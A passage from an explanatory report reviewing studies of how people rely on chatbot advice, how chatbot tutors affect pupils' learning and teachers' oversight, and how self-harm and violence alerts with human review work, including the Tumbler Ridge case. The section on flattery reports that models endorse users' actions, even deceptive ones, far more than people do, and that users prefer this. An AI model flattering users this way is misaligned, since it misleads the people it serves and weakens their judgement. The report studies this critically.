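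The two experiments probably had different results because the fund advice was much easier to use. The chatbot already had the fees and the amount invested, so the investor couldn't leave out anything important. There were only two options, and the chatbot could clearly recommend one. A medical chatbot that offers two or three possible illnesses leaves the user with more to work out. Clear advice is easier to follow, but that helps the user only if the advice is right.

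### Who checks the answer

Investors in the fund experiment had only the chat and their own arithmetic, but Tom can look up his deadline on a government website. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied whether people make such checks. They asked 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, with links to sources. People could also search the web using a button next to the chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

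Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. 82 people opened web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less, and people checked more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

Those beliefs about difficulty were a poor guide to the chatbot's mistakes. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot disagreed with it more, which made them more accurate when it was wrong but less accurate when it was right. Trust had the opposite effects. People who rated their own knowledge of AI and chatbots higher did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right. This suggests that teaching people how chatbots fail might help, although people who already know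 about chatbots may differ from others in many ways that a course can't change.

Opening ordinary web pages didn't predict a more accurate final answer, but consulting another AI tool did. The government's website could still help Tom, because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions with confusing search results and took the wrong answer options from misleading pages. Looking up a notice period on an official page is easier, as long as the tenant knows which rules apply to him.

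### Following personal advice

People who ask a chatbot about a job or a marriage may have no official page to check its advice against. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied what people do with such advice in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a health, career or relationship problem of their own, while a control group talked about hobbies.

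Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the chatbot personal details beforehand raised the figure for this first group from 73.6% to 77.7%. A chatbot that has access to months of conversations would have far more information about its user, so the effect could be larger in ordinary use.

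People who often follow a chatbot's advice aren't over-relying on it if the advice is sound, and most of the advice in this trial was. The researchers found potential harm in only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, and a filter stopped those messages from reaching anyone. The trial therefore can't show how people would have treated harmful advice.

The trial suggests that people don't become much more selective when more is at stake. Participants followed over 60% of the advice that software rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Of the people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. Following good advice on a serious matter isn't a mistake, but ideally people would check it first, and their reports of following it don't show whether they did. Another limitation is that most participants discussed fairly low-stakes problems.

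The advice didn't improve people's well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice had better well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show how they would have felt without one.

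These results come from what people told the researchers. Some may have claimed to follow the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it, which could inflate the figures in both groups.

### Flattery, warmth and confidence

Users may also like advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users or flatters them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. For example, if people endorsed 40 out of 100 actions, the models would endorse 60.

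The same paper describes two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their own lives. Sycophantic replies made people less inclined to act for the other person's benefit. But people rated these harmful replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on users to judge advice. A developer that trains its chatbot on such ratings could make it more sycophantic without meaning to.

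The evidence is less clear on how much flattery changes what people do after the conversation. Luettgau and colleagues found no link between the chatbot's overall level of sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. When they looked at flattery separately, they found that people who received more of it followed the advice more often. They hadn't planned this analysis, and people who are already keen to act may write in a way that attracts praise.

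Yazan and colleagues tested a friendly style by showing half of their participants answers that opened with "Amazing question!" and contained emojis and emotional language. The facts and links were the same as in the neutral version. When the answer was wrong, people using the friendly chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with it. However, they weren't significantly less accurate on those questions, perhaps because many people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong answer.

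Confidence is also an unreliable guide. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people in the United States to answer difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Their confidence rose more when they were wrong about whether to follow the advice than when they were right. One reason may be that people mistake polished writing for reliable information, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, and chatbots write fluently whether they are right or wrong. One person in the medical experiment trusted the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident".

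In at least one study, by Yazan and colleagues, people who were more confident in their final answer were more often right when the chatbot was wrong. But people who felt familiar with the topic did worse on those questions, possibly because knowing a little about a topic makes a plausible wrong answer sound right.

### What real conversations show

Most experiments use invented cases, but researchers know the right answer, which they don't when they study logs of real conversations.

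*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It looked for signs that a conversation might weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and roughly one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. By the paper's estimate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 of the first kind and 76,000 of the second.

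Risk also varied widely by topic. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and carried very little risk, so the rates for people seeking personal advice are probably higher than the overall figures.

Signs that the harm had happened were rarer than signs that it could happen, but a log ends when the user leaves. Suppose the chatbot gives Tom the wrong deadline and he thanks it. The log would be the same whether he then called an adviser who corrected the mistake or acted on the wrong date and lost his home. Some people check the advice elsewhere, so counting risky conversations can overstate the harm. Counting only visible harm can understate it, because most people have no reason to come back and report what happened.

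The gap affects other log studies too. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, more people may have sought help elsewhere than the 22% who mentioned it. Logs also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. For example, someone who believes a conspiracy theory after a conversation may have believed it beforehand. To find out, researchers would have to follow up with users, as Luettgau and colleagues did, and compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

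### Aids that make people more careful

Bo and colleagues also tested three ways to help people judge advice. One group saw a disclaimer after every answer reminding them to verify the information. Another saw red or pink highlighting on words that GPT-4o had generated with lower probability. A third saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out which answer it supported. Everyone answered each question alone before seeing the advice, which was wrong about half the time.

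On the law school questions, people who disagreed with the chatbot at first made these mistakes:

| Aid | Followed advice that didn't help | Rejected advice that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 42% |

The highlighting and the missing answer both reduced over-reliance, but people who had these aids also rejected more good advice. An aid will do this if it makes people warier of every answer. To reduce both kinds of mistake, it has to make them warier of wrong answers in particular.

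Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the chatbot is right in 50 of 100 disagreements with a user, the rates in the table imply that highlighting raises the number of correct decisions from 55 to 57. If the chatbot is right in 90, highlighting lowers the number from about 64 to 53. An aid that seems to help in an experiment with many wrong answers could therefore lead to more mistakes with a chatbot that is usually right.

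The increases in rejected good advice on these questions could have been due to chance. The trade-off was clearer in a second task, in which people estimated how many beans were in a jar. When the final calculation was left out, the share of people who moved at all towards harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards helpful advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Some people probably didn't think the calculation was worth the effort.

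The highlighting may also have been a poor test of stated uncertainty. It marked words to which the model had assigned lower probabilities, which weren't necessarily in claims likely to be false. The researchers had also made some of the advice wrong on purpose, so the highlighting may not have resembled the uncertainty in a model's natural mistakes. The coloured lights that helped physicians catch ChatGPT's errors used ratings from other AI models instead.

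The simple disclaimer was the only aid that significantly improved people's choices about when to follow the advice, and only on the law school questions. This is puzzling, because the same sentence appeared under every answer and so couldn't show which answers were wrong. It may have worked by making people reread the advice. The result could also be a fluke, since it only just reached statistical significance and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons. Even if the effect was real, people saw the disclaimer only a few times and might stop noticing it after a month. Warnings remain common in newer models, though their form varies. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a test on mental health questions, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended a professional in 90.6% of replies but almost never said that it wasn't a doctor.

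Making people commit to an answer before they see the advice is a kind of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a task so that people have to think. It doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and those without a further aid still followed 56% of the unhelpful advice that differed from their first answer. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so answering first may still have helped a little. It should help most when people know something about the question. If Tom has no idea how long he has, his first guess gives him little to compare with the chatbot's answer.

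Sources would help Tom more, but only if he opened them. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people reached only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited through the chatbot's links. People who wanted to check an answer nearly always ran their own search.

Someone who opens every link in a chatbot's answer may still not learn that relevant studies are missing. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to support their answers to medical questions with clinical studies. They compared the results with reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical evidence. On average, a reply cited 39.2% of the studies that Cochrane's experts had included.

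### Newer chatbots

Those tests used models from 2026, but they didn't measure what users did with the answers. The experiments with users all tested older models. Greubel and colleagues ran theirs in April and May 2026, but on GPT-5 mini, a small version of a 2025 model. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether the people using them would benefit.

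A chatbot can ask for information that users leave out, which is some reason for optimism. In the Boston clinic study, AMIE interviewed real patients, and its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases. The 2024 models mentioned a relevant condition to users much less often, although the patients and the scoring were different. The Boston study didn't test whether patients could choose correctly from AMIE's list without a doctor.

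If a chatbot for tenants asked Tom for the facts it needed and then gave him one clear date, he would be less likely to leave out something important or misread the answer. But if the date were wrong, he might be more likely to act on it because it was clear. A developer should therefore test this design with real tenants and include some wrong dates.

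## Do students learn less when they rely on a chatbot, and do teachers notice?

A chatbot that gives Tom the right deadline has done its job even if he could never have worked out the date himself, but Maya's tutor also has to help her learn to do the work herself. If it correctly tells her that 3(x + 2) is 3x + 6 and she copies this down, her worksheet will be right, but she may still be unable to expand 4(x + 5) in an exam. Pupils can rely too much on a chatbot even if it never makes a mistake, so a teacher who only checks its answers for errors will miss the problem. To find out whether pupils have learned anything, someone has to test them without the chatbot.

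### The trial in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025) with nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Pupils in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session a teacher went over a topic on the board, pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades, so they had a reason to copy answers during practice.

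Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes had just their books and notes. Others also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot told to help with the problem. A third group had a guarded tutor, which was the same model instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also contained the correct solution and a list of likely mistakes, both written by teachers. For a problem about parallel lines, for example, the instructions included what to say to a pupil who read the slope off the equation before rearranging it.

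The scores below for the two chatbot groups add the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average for classes without one.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The size of the exam loss is uncertain, because a simpler comparison that the researchers had registered in advance put it at 3.5 points instead of 5.4, or about 11% instead of 17%. Pupils took the exam straight after the practice, so the trial didn't measure whether they were still behind at the end of the year.

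The guarded tutor prevented nearly all of the loss, but its pupils did no better in the exam than pupils with books, even though their practice scores had been more than twice as high. The tutor combined hints with teachers' solutions, so the trial doesn't show which of these prevented the loss.

Pupils' messages suggest that copying caused the loss. In the first session, 38% of pupils' opening messages to the plain chatbot just repeated the question and 29% asked for the answer. In the fourth session, pupils with the plain chatbot most often opened by asking for the answer, while pupils with the guarded tutor most often opened with their own attempt.

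### What pupils thought they had learned

Bastani and colleagues also asked pupils after each exam how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those who had used the plain chatbot did worse than the pupils with books but didn't think they had. Those who had used the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done better. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time than the pupils with books to have the AI's help.

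A school that surveys its pupils could therefore get good reviews for a chatbot that makes them learn less. But students don't always misjudge the effect. In a later American experiment, described below, students who had used AI estimated its effect on their test scores fairly accurately, while students who had not used it expected it to help more than it did.

### Whether pupils notice the tutor's mistakes

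The researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. It used the wrong method in 42% of its answers, and in 8% it used the right method but made an arithmetic error.

Pupils seem to have copied the chatbot's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The researchers' model implies that the chatbot raised practice scores by about 36 percentage points on problems it always solved correctly. On problems where its method was always wrong, pupils would have scored about 9 points below those who had only books. Errors in arithmetic, which a high-school pupil should find easier to spot, lowered practice scores about as much as errors in method. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils either couldn't detect the mistakes or didn't try to check. This evidence is indirect because the error rates come from the researchers'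 own questions to the chatbot, not from the replies that pupils saw.

The wrong methods had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. One explanation is that pupils hadn't absorbed the method, whether it was right or wrong. If Maya copies 3x + 2 without reading it, she may forget the false rule as quickly as she would have forgotten the true one. A pupil who studies the wrong explanation carefully could be worse off. The trial can't test this with the guarded tutor, because teachers had given that tutor the right solutions.

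Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so fewer worksheets should contain errors, but this accuracy doesn't give pupils any more reason to think.

### Trials that found gains

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that students can learn more with an ordinary chatbot. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. About half could use AI, and most of those who did used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without AI.

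Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on a five-question test, or about a third of a question. That gain would move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead on a ten-question test, or about half a question. With gains this small, it would be unwise to base a school policy on this trial alone.

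The students' task helps to explain why the results differed from those in Turkey. A pupil who is given the answer to a maths problem misses the practice, but a student who asks ChatGPT to explain gene editing still has to read the explanation. Explaining concepts was the most common use, and students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. According to Contractor and Reyes, those who mainly had AI explain things kept their test gains a week later, whereas those who had it write for them lost their essay gains when they had to write alone. However, students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

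Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers had a much larger part. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms. For eight weeks, some of the teachers used Guided Learning, Gemini's study mode, in half of their lessons. The trial's plan in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, included training for these teachers. Their pupils scored 0.26 SD higher on a final test without AI than pupils who had ordinary lessons.

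This is encouraging because the trial was long and took place in real classrooms. But Google was testing its own product. The comparison was with ordinary lessons, and no group used Gemini without a teacher in charge, so the gain might have come from the chatbot, the teachers' guidance, the extra attention to maths or some mixture of these.

Whether a chatbot gives hints or answers may explain why some trials find gains and others losses, but the evidence is mixed. One smaller study, an experiment by Hou and colleagues (2026) described by Contractor and Reyes, fits this explanation well. In it, 95 undergraduates reviewed unfamiliar engineering material. Those who had a structured way of prompting the AI scored 0.86 SD higher than those with lecture slides, while those who used it without guidance gained only 0.09 SD. In a trial by Franco and colleagues, however, neither guided nor unrestricted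 access made a clear difference on an unaided exam, and the estimate was slightly worse for guided access (−0.12 SD) than for unrestricted access (0.04 SD). Students with AI also attempted fewer practice questions, which would limit how much a tutor that withholds answers could help.

| Trial | Help from AI | Compared with | Effect on an unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain chatbot | Books and notes | −0.19 SD |
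| Contractor and Reyes | Any chatbot | Web and library, no AI | +0.27 SD |
| Google, Sierra Leone | Teacher-led guided mode | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Hou and colleagues | Guided use | Lecture slides | +0.86 SD |
| Franco and colleagues | Guided use | No AI | −0.12 SD, not significant |

Contractor and Reyes pooled 22 estimates from 13 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. They observe that learners often did worse when AI could do the practice for them and better when it was designed to coach them. That reading is reasonable, but the experiments also differ in age group, subject, length and test, so it is hard to attribute the results to design alone.

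Newer studies test more capable tutors. In *StudentBench* (2026), one-hour sessions with one AI tutor for the GRE (a graduate school entrance exam) produced gains statistically equivalent to those from sessions with an expert human tutor, at a tiny fraction of the cost. In the maths part, students practised more when the AI replied faster, and those who answered more practice questions correctly gained more. Adults preparing for an exam have strong reasons to do the work, so the result may not apply to thirteen-year-olds. In a larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), Li, Bray and colleagues tested AI that university teachers had designed for their own courses.

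It is uncertain whether the results from older models still hold. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between model versions, perhaps because the learning tasks rarely needed the better model. But it compared models such as ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, both long out of date.

Average gains can also hide pupils who fall behind. Lehmann and two colleagues found in *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) that chatbots widened the gap between students who already knew a lot about the subject and those who didn't. At Middlebury, gains tended to be larger for students with better grades. In Turkey, by contrast, the plain chatbot had no clear effect on the spread of exam scores. If the gap does widen, the pupils who most need a teacher to step in may be the ones whose practice work appears to have improved the most.

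### AI that advises the tutor

One way to stop pupils from copying a chatbot's answers is to have the chatbot advise their tutor instead of them. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) was the first randomised trial of AI support for live tutoring. While a tutor chatted with a pupil, the tool suggested replies based on different teaching strategies, and the tutor could choose one and edit it. Tutors with the tool more often used strategies that get pupils to think, and their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic.

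The tutors were novices, teaching mostly Hispanic pupils in one school district in the southern United States. Experienced teachers might gain less from the suggestions. The researchers left the effect on achievement scores to later work, in which pupils would need to spend more time with tutors who had the tool.

The LearnLM trial at Eedi gave the model a larger role by letting it write the messages for a tutor to approve. In both trials a tutor could see every message, so neither can show what happens when one teacher has thirty pupils using a chatbot at once.

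### What teachers can see

The results in Turkey would have misled a teacher who judged pupils by their practice work, since the classes with the plain chatbot seemed to be doing much better than those with books. A teacher and a member of staff were in the room, mainly to stop pupils from opening other websites, and their presence didn't prevent the copying. But nobody had asked them to follow the chats, so the trial doesn't show that teachers can't notice over-reliance when they look for it.

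Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2024) interviewed six university English teachers in South Korea for *Designing Prompt Analytics Dashboards to Analyze Student-ChatGPT Interactions in EFL Writing*. The interviews took place during a course in which students wrote essays with ChatGPT's help, and the researchers showed the teachers chat logs beside the changes students had made to their essays. One teacher had seen a few students paste in paragraphs without reading them. Teachers described checking for copying as the most tedious part of their extra work, and one thought it was almost impossible to check every suspected case.

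The logs were also hard to interpret. Most of the teachers discouraged students from asking for whole paragraphs, but one pointed out that weak writers often get stuck at the start and could use a generated paragraph as a model for their structure. Counting requests for text wouldn't distinguish a student who did this from one who used the paragraph in place of their own writing, so a teacher has to read the request, the reply and what the student did with it.

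*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype meant to save teachers from reading every student's chatbot conversations. A second AI summarises each conversation, sorts the student's requests into types and flags risks such as repeatedly asking for answers. The researchers loaded it with 230 conversations from a programming class of 22 students, which would take more than 11 hours to read at three minutes each.

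Six instructors tried the prototype in a workshop and rated it, on average, 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.0 for trustworthiness. These ratings don't show that the summaries were accurate. A summary can easily report that a student asked "what is the answer?", but it's much harder for software to determine whether a student who asked for an explanation understood it.

Summaries also reduce students' privacy, though less than a live view of every word, which teachers rejected when Krullaars tried it. Ma and colleagues hide the raw conversations by default and filter out sensitive information before storing them, so that students don't hold back questions.

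Neither study tested whether seeing pupils' chats changes how teachers teach or how much pupils learn. The instructors in the workshop looked at old conversations from 2024, so they couldn't have helped those students.

A small study in Singapore suggests that teachers' impressions are not a reliable measure of learning. Yunus, Gay and Lee (2025), in *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness*, worked with vocational lecturers to build StudyBuddy, a chatbot for students preparing for exams. Lecturers reported fewer repeated questions, smoother work and more confident students. Overall exam results didn't improve significantly, and the gap between stronger and weaker students grew. The paper also reports that students who used the chatbot matched or beat strong earlier cohorts, which could be true without an overall improvement if the better students were the ones who used it. Without random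 assignment, it is hard to tell how StudyBuddy affected learning. The lecturers were probably right that it made teaching easier, but that is weak evidence that students learned more.

### How to test teacher oversight

An inexpensive first step would be to test whether teachers can tell which pupils rely too much on the chatbot. Researchers could repeat the Turkish sessions and ask teachers to predict each pupil's exam score before the exam. Some teachers would see only the practice work, others would also see summaries of the chats, and a third group would get a sample of transcripts. If the summaries didn't improve the predictions, researchers would have little reason to expect them to improve teaching.

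The next step would be a trial in which every class uses the same chatbot and researchers randomly assign each class's teacher to see nothing, summaries, or summaries plus transcripts they can open when they have a reason to. Teachers would need paid time to read and respond, or the trial would mostly measure how busy they are. Researchers should record what teachers do with the information, such as reteaching a topic or changing the chatbot's instructions, and test pupils some weeks later without access to AI. They should also ask pupils whether they avoided asking the chatbot some questions because a teacher might see them.

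Such a trial would need about 210 classes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, assuming that oversight raises scores by 0.1 SD, classes have 25 pupils, and a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes. Testing pupils beforehand could reduce that number considerably. The trial in Sierra Leone had 48 classrooms in total. Eedi's *Launched* announces another trial with Google DeepMind, of a constrained AI tutor with 1,525 pupils in ten UK schools over 12 weeks. Researchers should learn more from it about how such tutors affect learning over a term, but to learn what teachers' oversight adds, they have to vary the oversight while keeping the tutor the same.

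## Do alerts and human review reach people at risk?

Maya's teacher can correct a wrong step in her notes a week later, but if Maya tells her chatbot tutor that she wants to hurt herself, waiting a week for help may be too late. Some developers and schools therefore use software to flag such messages. A trained person reads the conversation and, if the danger looks real, alerts someone who can help. But the software can miss the message, the reviewer can misjudge it, and the person alerted may be asleep.

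### How an alert works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert for adults:

1. The user names one other adult, who has a week to accept the role.
2. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger.
3. If they find it, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to reach out first.
4. A small, specially trained team reviews the situation, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target.
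5. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message asking them to check in. It gives the general reason but nothing from the chat.

A help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, adds that reviewers don't receive a conversation unless the user has seen the warning. This is fair to users, but because the warning comes before a human checks the flag, people the software flagged by mistake see it too. The feature is also unavailable in accounts run by universities and firms, so a student who confides in her university's version of ChatGPT can't have a friend alerted this way.

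Who hears about a danger depends on the user's age and on who might get hurt. The table draws on the same documents and on OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

| Situation | Who may hear about it |
|---|---|
| An adult with a trusted contact may be suicidal | The contact |
| An adult without one may be suicidal | Only the user, whom ChatGPT directs to a helpline |
| A teenager with a linked parent shows acute distress | The parent, without access to the chat |
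| Anyone poses an imminent and credible risk to others | The police |

The second row reflects a deliberate choice by OpenAI. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The 2026 account still mentions police only for harm to others.

### Why most alerts can be false

A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are at risk. A classifier, meaning software that sorts messages into types, flags 90% of the people at risk and 1% of everyone else. It produces 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about 8% are true. Reviewing all the alerts at five minutes each would take about 900 hours.

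If *p* is the share of users at risk, *r* the share of them that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other users it flags, the share of alerts that are true is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* produces more false alerts than true ones. A developer can raise the threshold for an alert, but it will then miss more people:

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
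|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom it flags | 900 | 700 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 100 | 300 |
| False alerts | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 8% | 41% |
| Review time | about 900 hours | about 140 hours |

Human review can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the true alerts and mistakenly pass on 5% of the false ones. With the original threshold, they would send about 1,310 notifications, of which 810 (62%) would be correct, compared with 8% without review. But the process would miss 190 people at risk instead of 100, because reviewers would dismiss some true alerts and couldn't recover anyone the classifier missed. They would also read about eleven false alerts for every true one, and Sterz and colleagues expect this kind of work to make people careless.

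### How many people show signs of suicidal planning

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company warns that these estimates could change materially as its methods improve, and a footnote makes the same point about rare events as the example above. The 0.15% is based on what people write, so it doesn't measure how many are in danger.

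If a billion people used ChatGPT in a week, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people. Spending five minutes on each would take 125,000 hours, the full working week of more than 3,000 reviewers, even with no false alarms. OpenAI describes the team that reviews alerts for trusted contacts as small. It can be small because the feature covers only people who have signed up, and perhaps also because an alert requires much more than an explicit sign of planning.

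For most people at risk, then, the main safeguard is probably the chatbot's own reply. OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated grading rated 91% of its replies as meeting OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the rate in ordinary use should be higher.

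OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so a model that first recommended a helpline might later give a harmful answer. Two months later, it reported over 95% reliability on a new set of challenging long conversations. That figure comes from the company's own tests of models it has since replaced.

### What teachers want from alerts

Human review is more likely to work for a school than for a developer with a billion users. Suppose 5 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in serious distress. The classifier from the example would flag four or five of them and about ten others, so roughly 31% of its alerts would be correct. Reading all the alerts would take a little over an hour. The reviewer could also be someone who knows a pupil's circumstances, such as the recent death of a grandmother.

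But pupils also test limits. Yeo's *LLM Safety in an Educational Context* describes a project on Singapore's national learning platform, which includes a chatbot called the Learning Assistant. The researchers selected 120 conversations from five weeks of real lessons, favouring those that were hard to judge. Twelve educators decided whether each one called for a teacher to step in, then explained their reasoning in interviews.

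Pupils often told the chatbot to do their work, went off topic or insulted it. Some described painful events that fell short of self-harm but still needed a follow-up from an adult, while others told shocking stories to make mischief. If stories like these made the classifier flag 3% of the other pupils instead of 1%, only about 13% of the school's alerts would be correct.

The project added categories that ordinary safety filters lack, such as student distress and emotional overreliance. In Yeo's proposed system, an AI model checks every conversation and notifies a teacher about the urgent ones. The teacher sees the whole exchange, because a single message can look alarming out of context. The educators cared more about accuracy than speed, since false alarms would make teachers distrust the system and missed cases would leave pupils without help.

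This design is sensible and more demanding than England's standards for school products, which specify an alert to a supervisor. But the system was still being piloted, and the paper gives no figures for its accuracy. The 120 conversations can't provide them either, because the researchers chose difficult cases rather than a typical sample. Yeo also doesn't establish how much work teachers would have to do to check the alerts.

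### The account OpenAI flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an eighteen-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier because she had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

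O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it then required for a referral to the police. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

The classifier and the reviewers had both identified the account, so in this case the alert stopped at the decision about whom to tell. A rule that requires evidence of an imminent plan will miss people who write about violence without naming a target or a date, and an attacker has little reason to give a chatbot those details.

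OpenAI had loosened the rule by the time of the letter. A case can now qualify even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to police under the new criteria. She dated the change only to "several months ago", and the company didn't tell reporters exactly when it happened, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the change came before the shooting, reviewing previously banned accounts under the new criteria might have caught this one. Solomon later said that OpenAI would apply its new standards to past cases, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

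Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, though British Columbia claims in a lawsuit that it could have. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. The chats might have changed how police saw the danger, or police might have filed them without acting on them.

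This account is also easy to pick out now that everyone knows what its owner did. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers see 2,000 accounts a year with similar messages, and two of the users go on to attack someone. If OpenAI refers all 2,000, the police will hear about 1,998 people who would have hurt nobody. Referring them all may still be worthwhile if an officer makes a quiet call or asks a local mental health team to visit, but it is much harder to defend if armed police turn up at the home of a teenager who was writing a crime story.

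A ban offers weak protection if no one outside the company hears about it, because the developer can no longer monitor the user, who can open a new account or switch to another chatbot. O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban and a direct line to Canadian police. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end chats in which a user fixates on violence, and that the company might pause the user's account if this happens repeatedly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that since July the company has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and is working on similar notices for pauses.

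OpenAI said in the same announcement that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. Without those details, the number can't show whether the looser rule finds more dangerous people or just gives the police more names.

### Whether people stop confiding

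Every false alert lets a stranger read a private conversation. In the example with a million users, reviewers read the messages of 9,990 people who are not at risk in order to see those of 900 who are. Many people would accept this to save lives, but the trade-off gets worse if being read leads people at risk to hide their thoughts.

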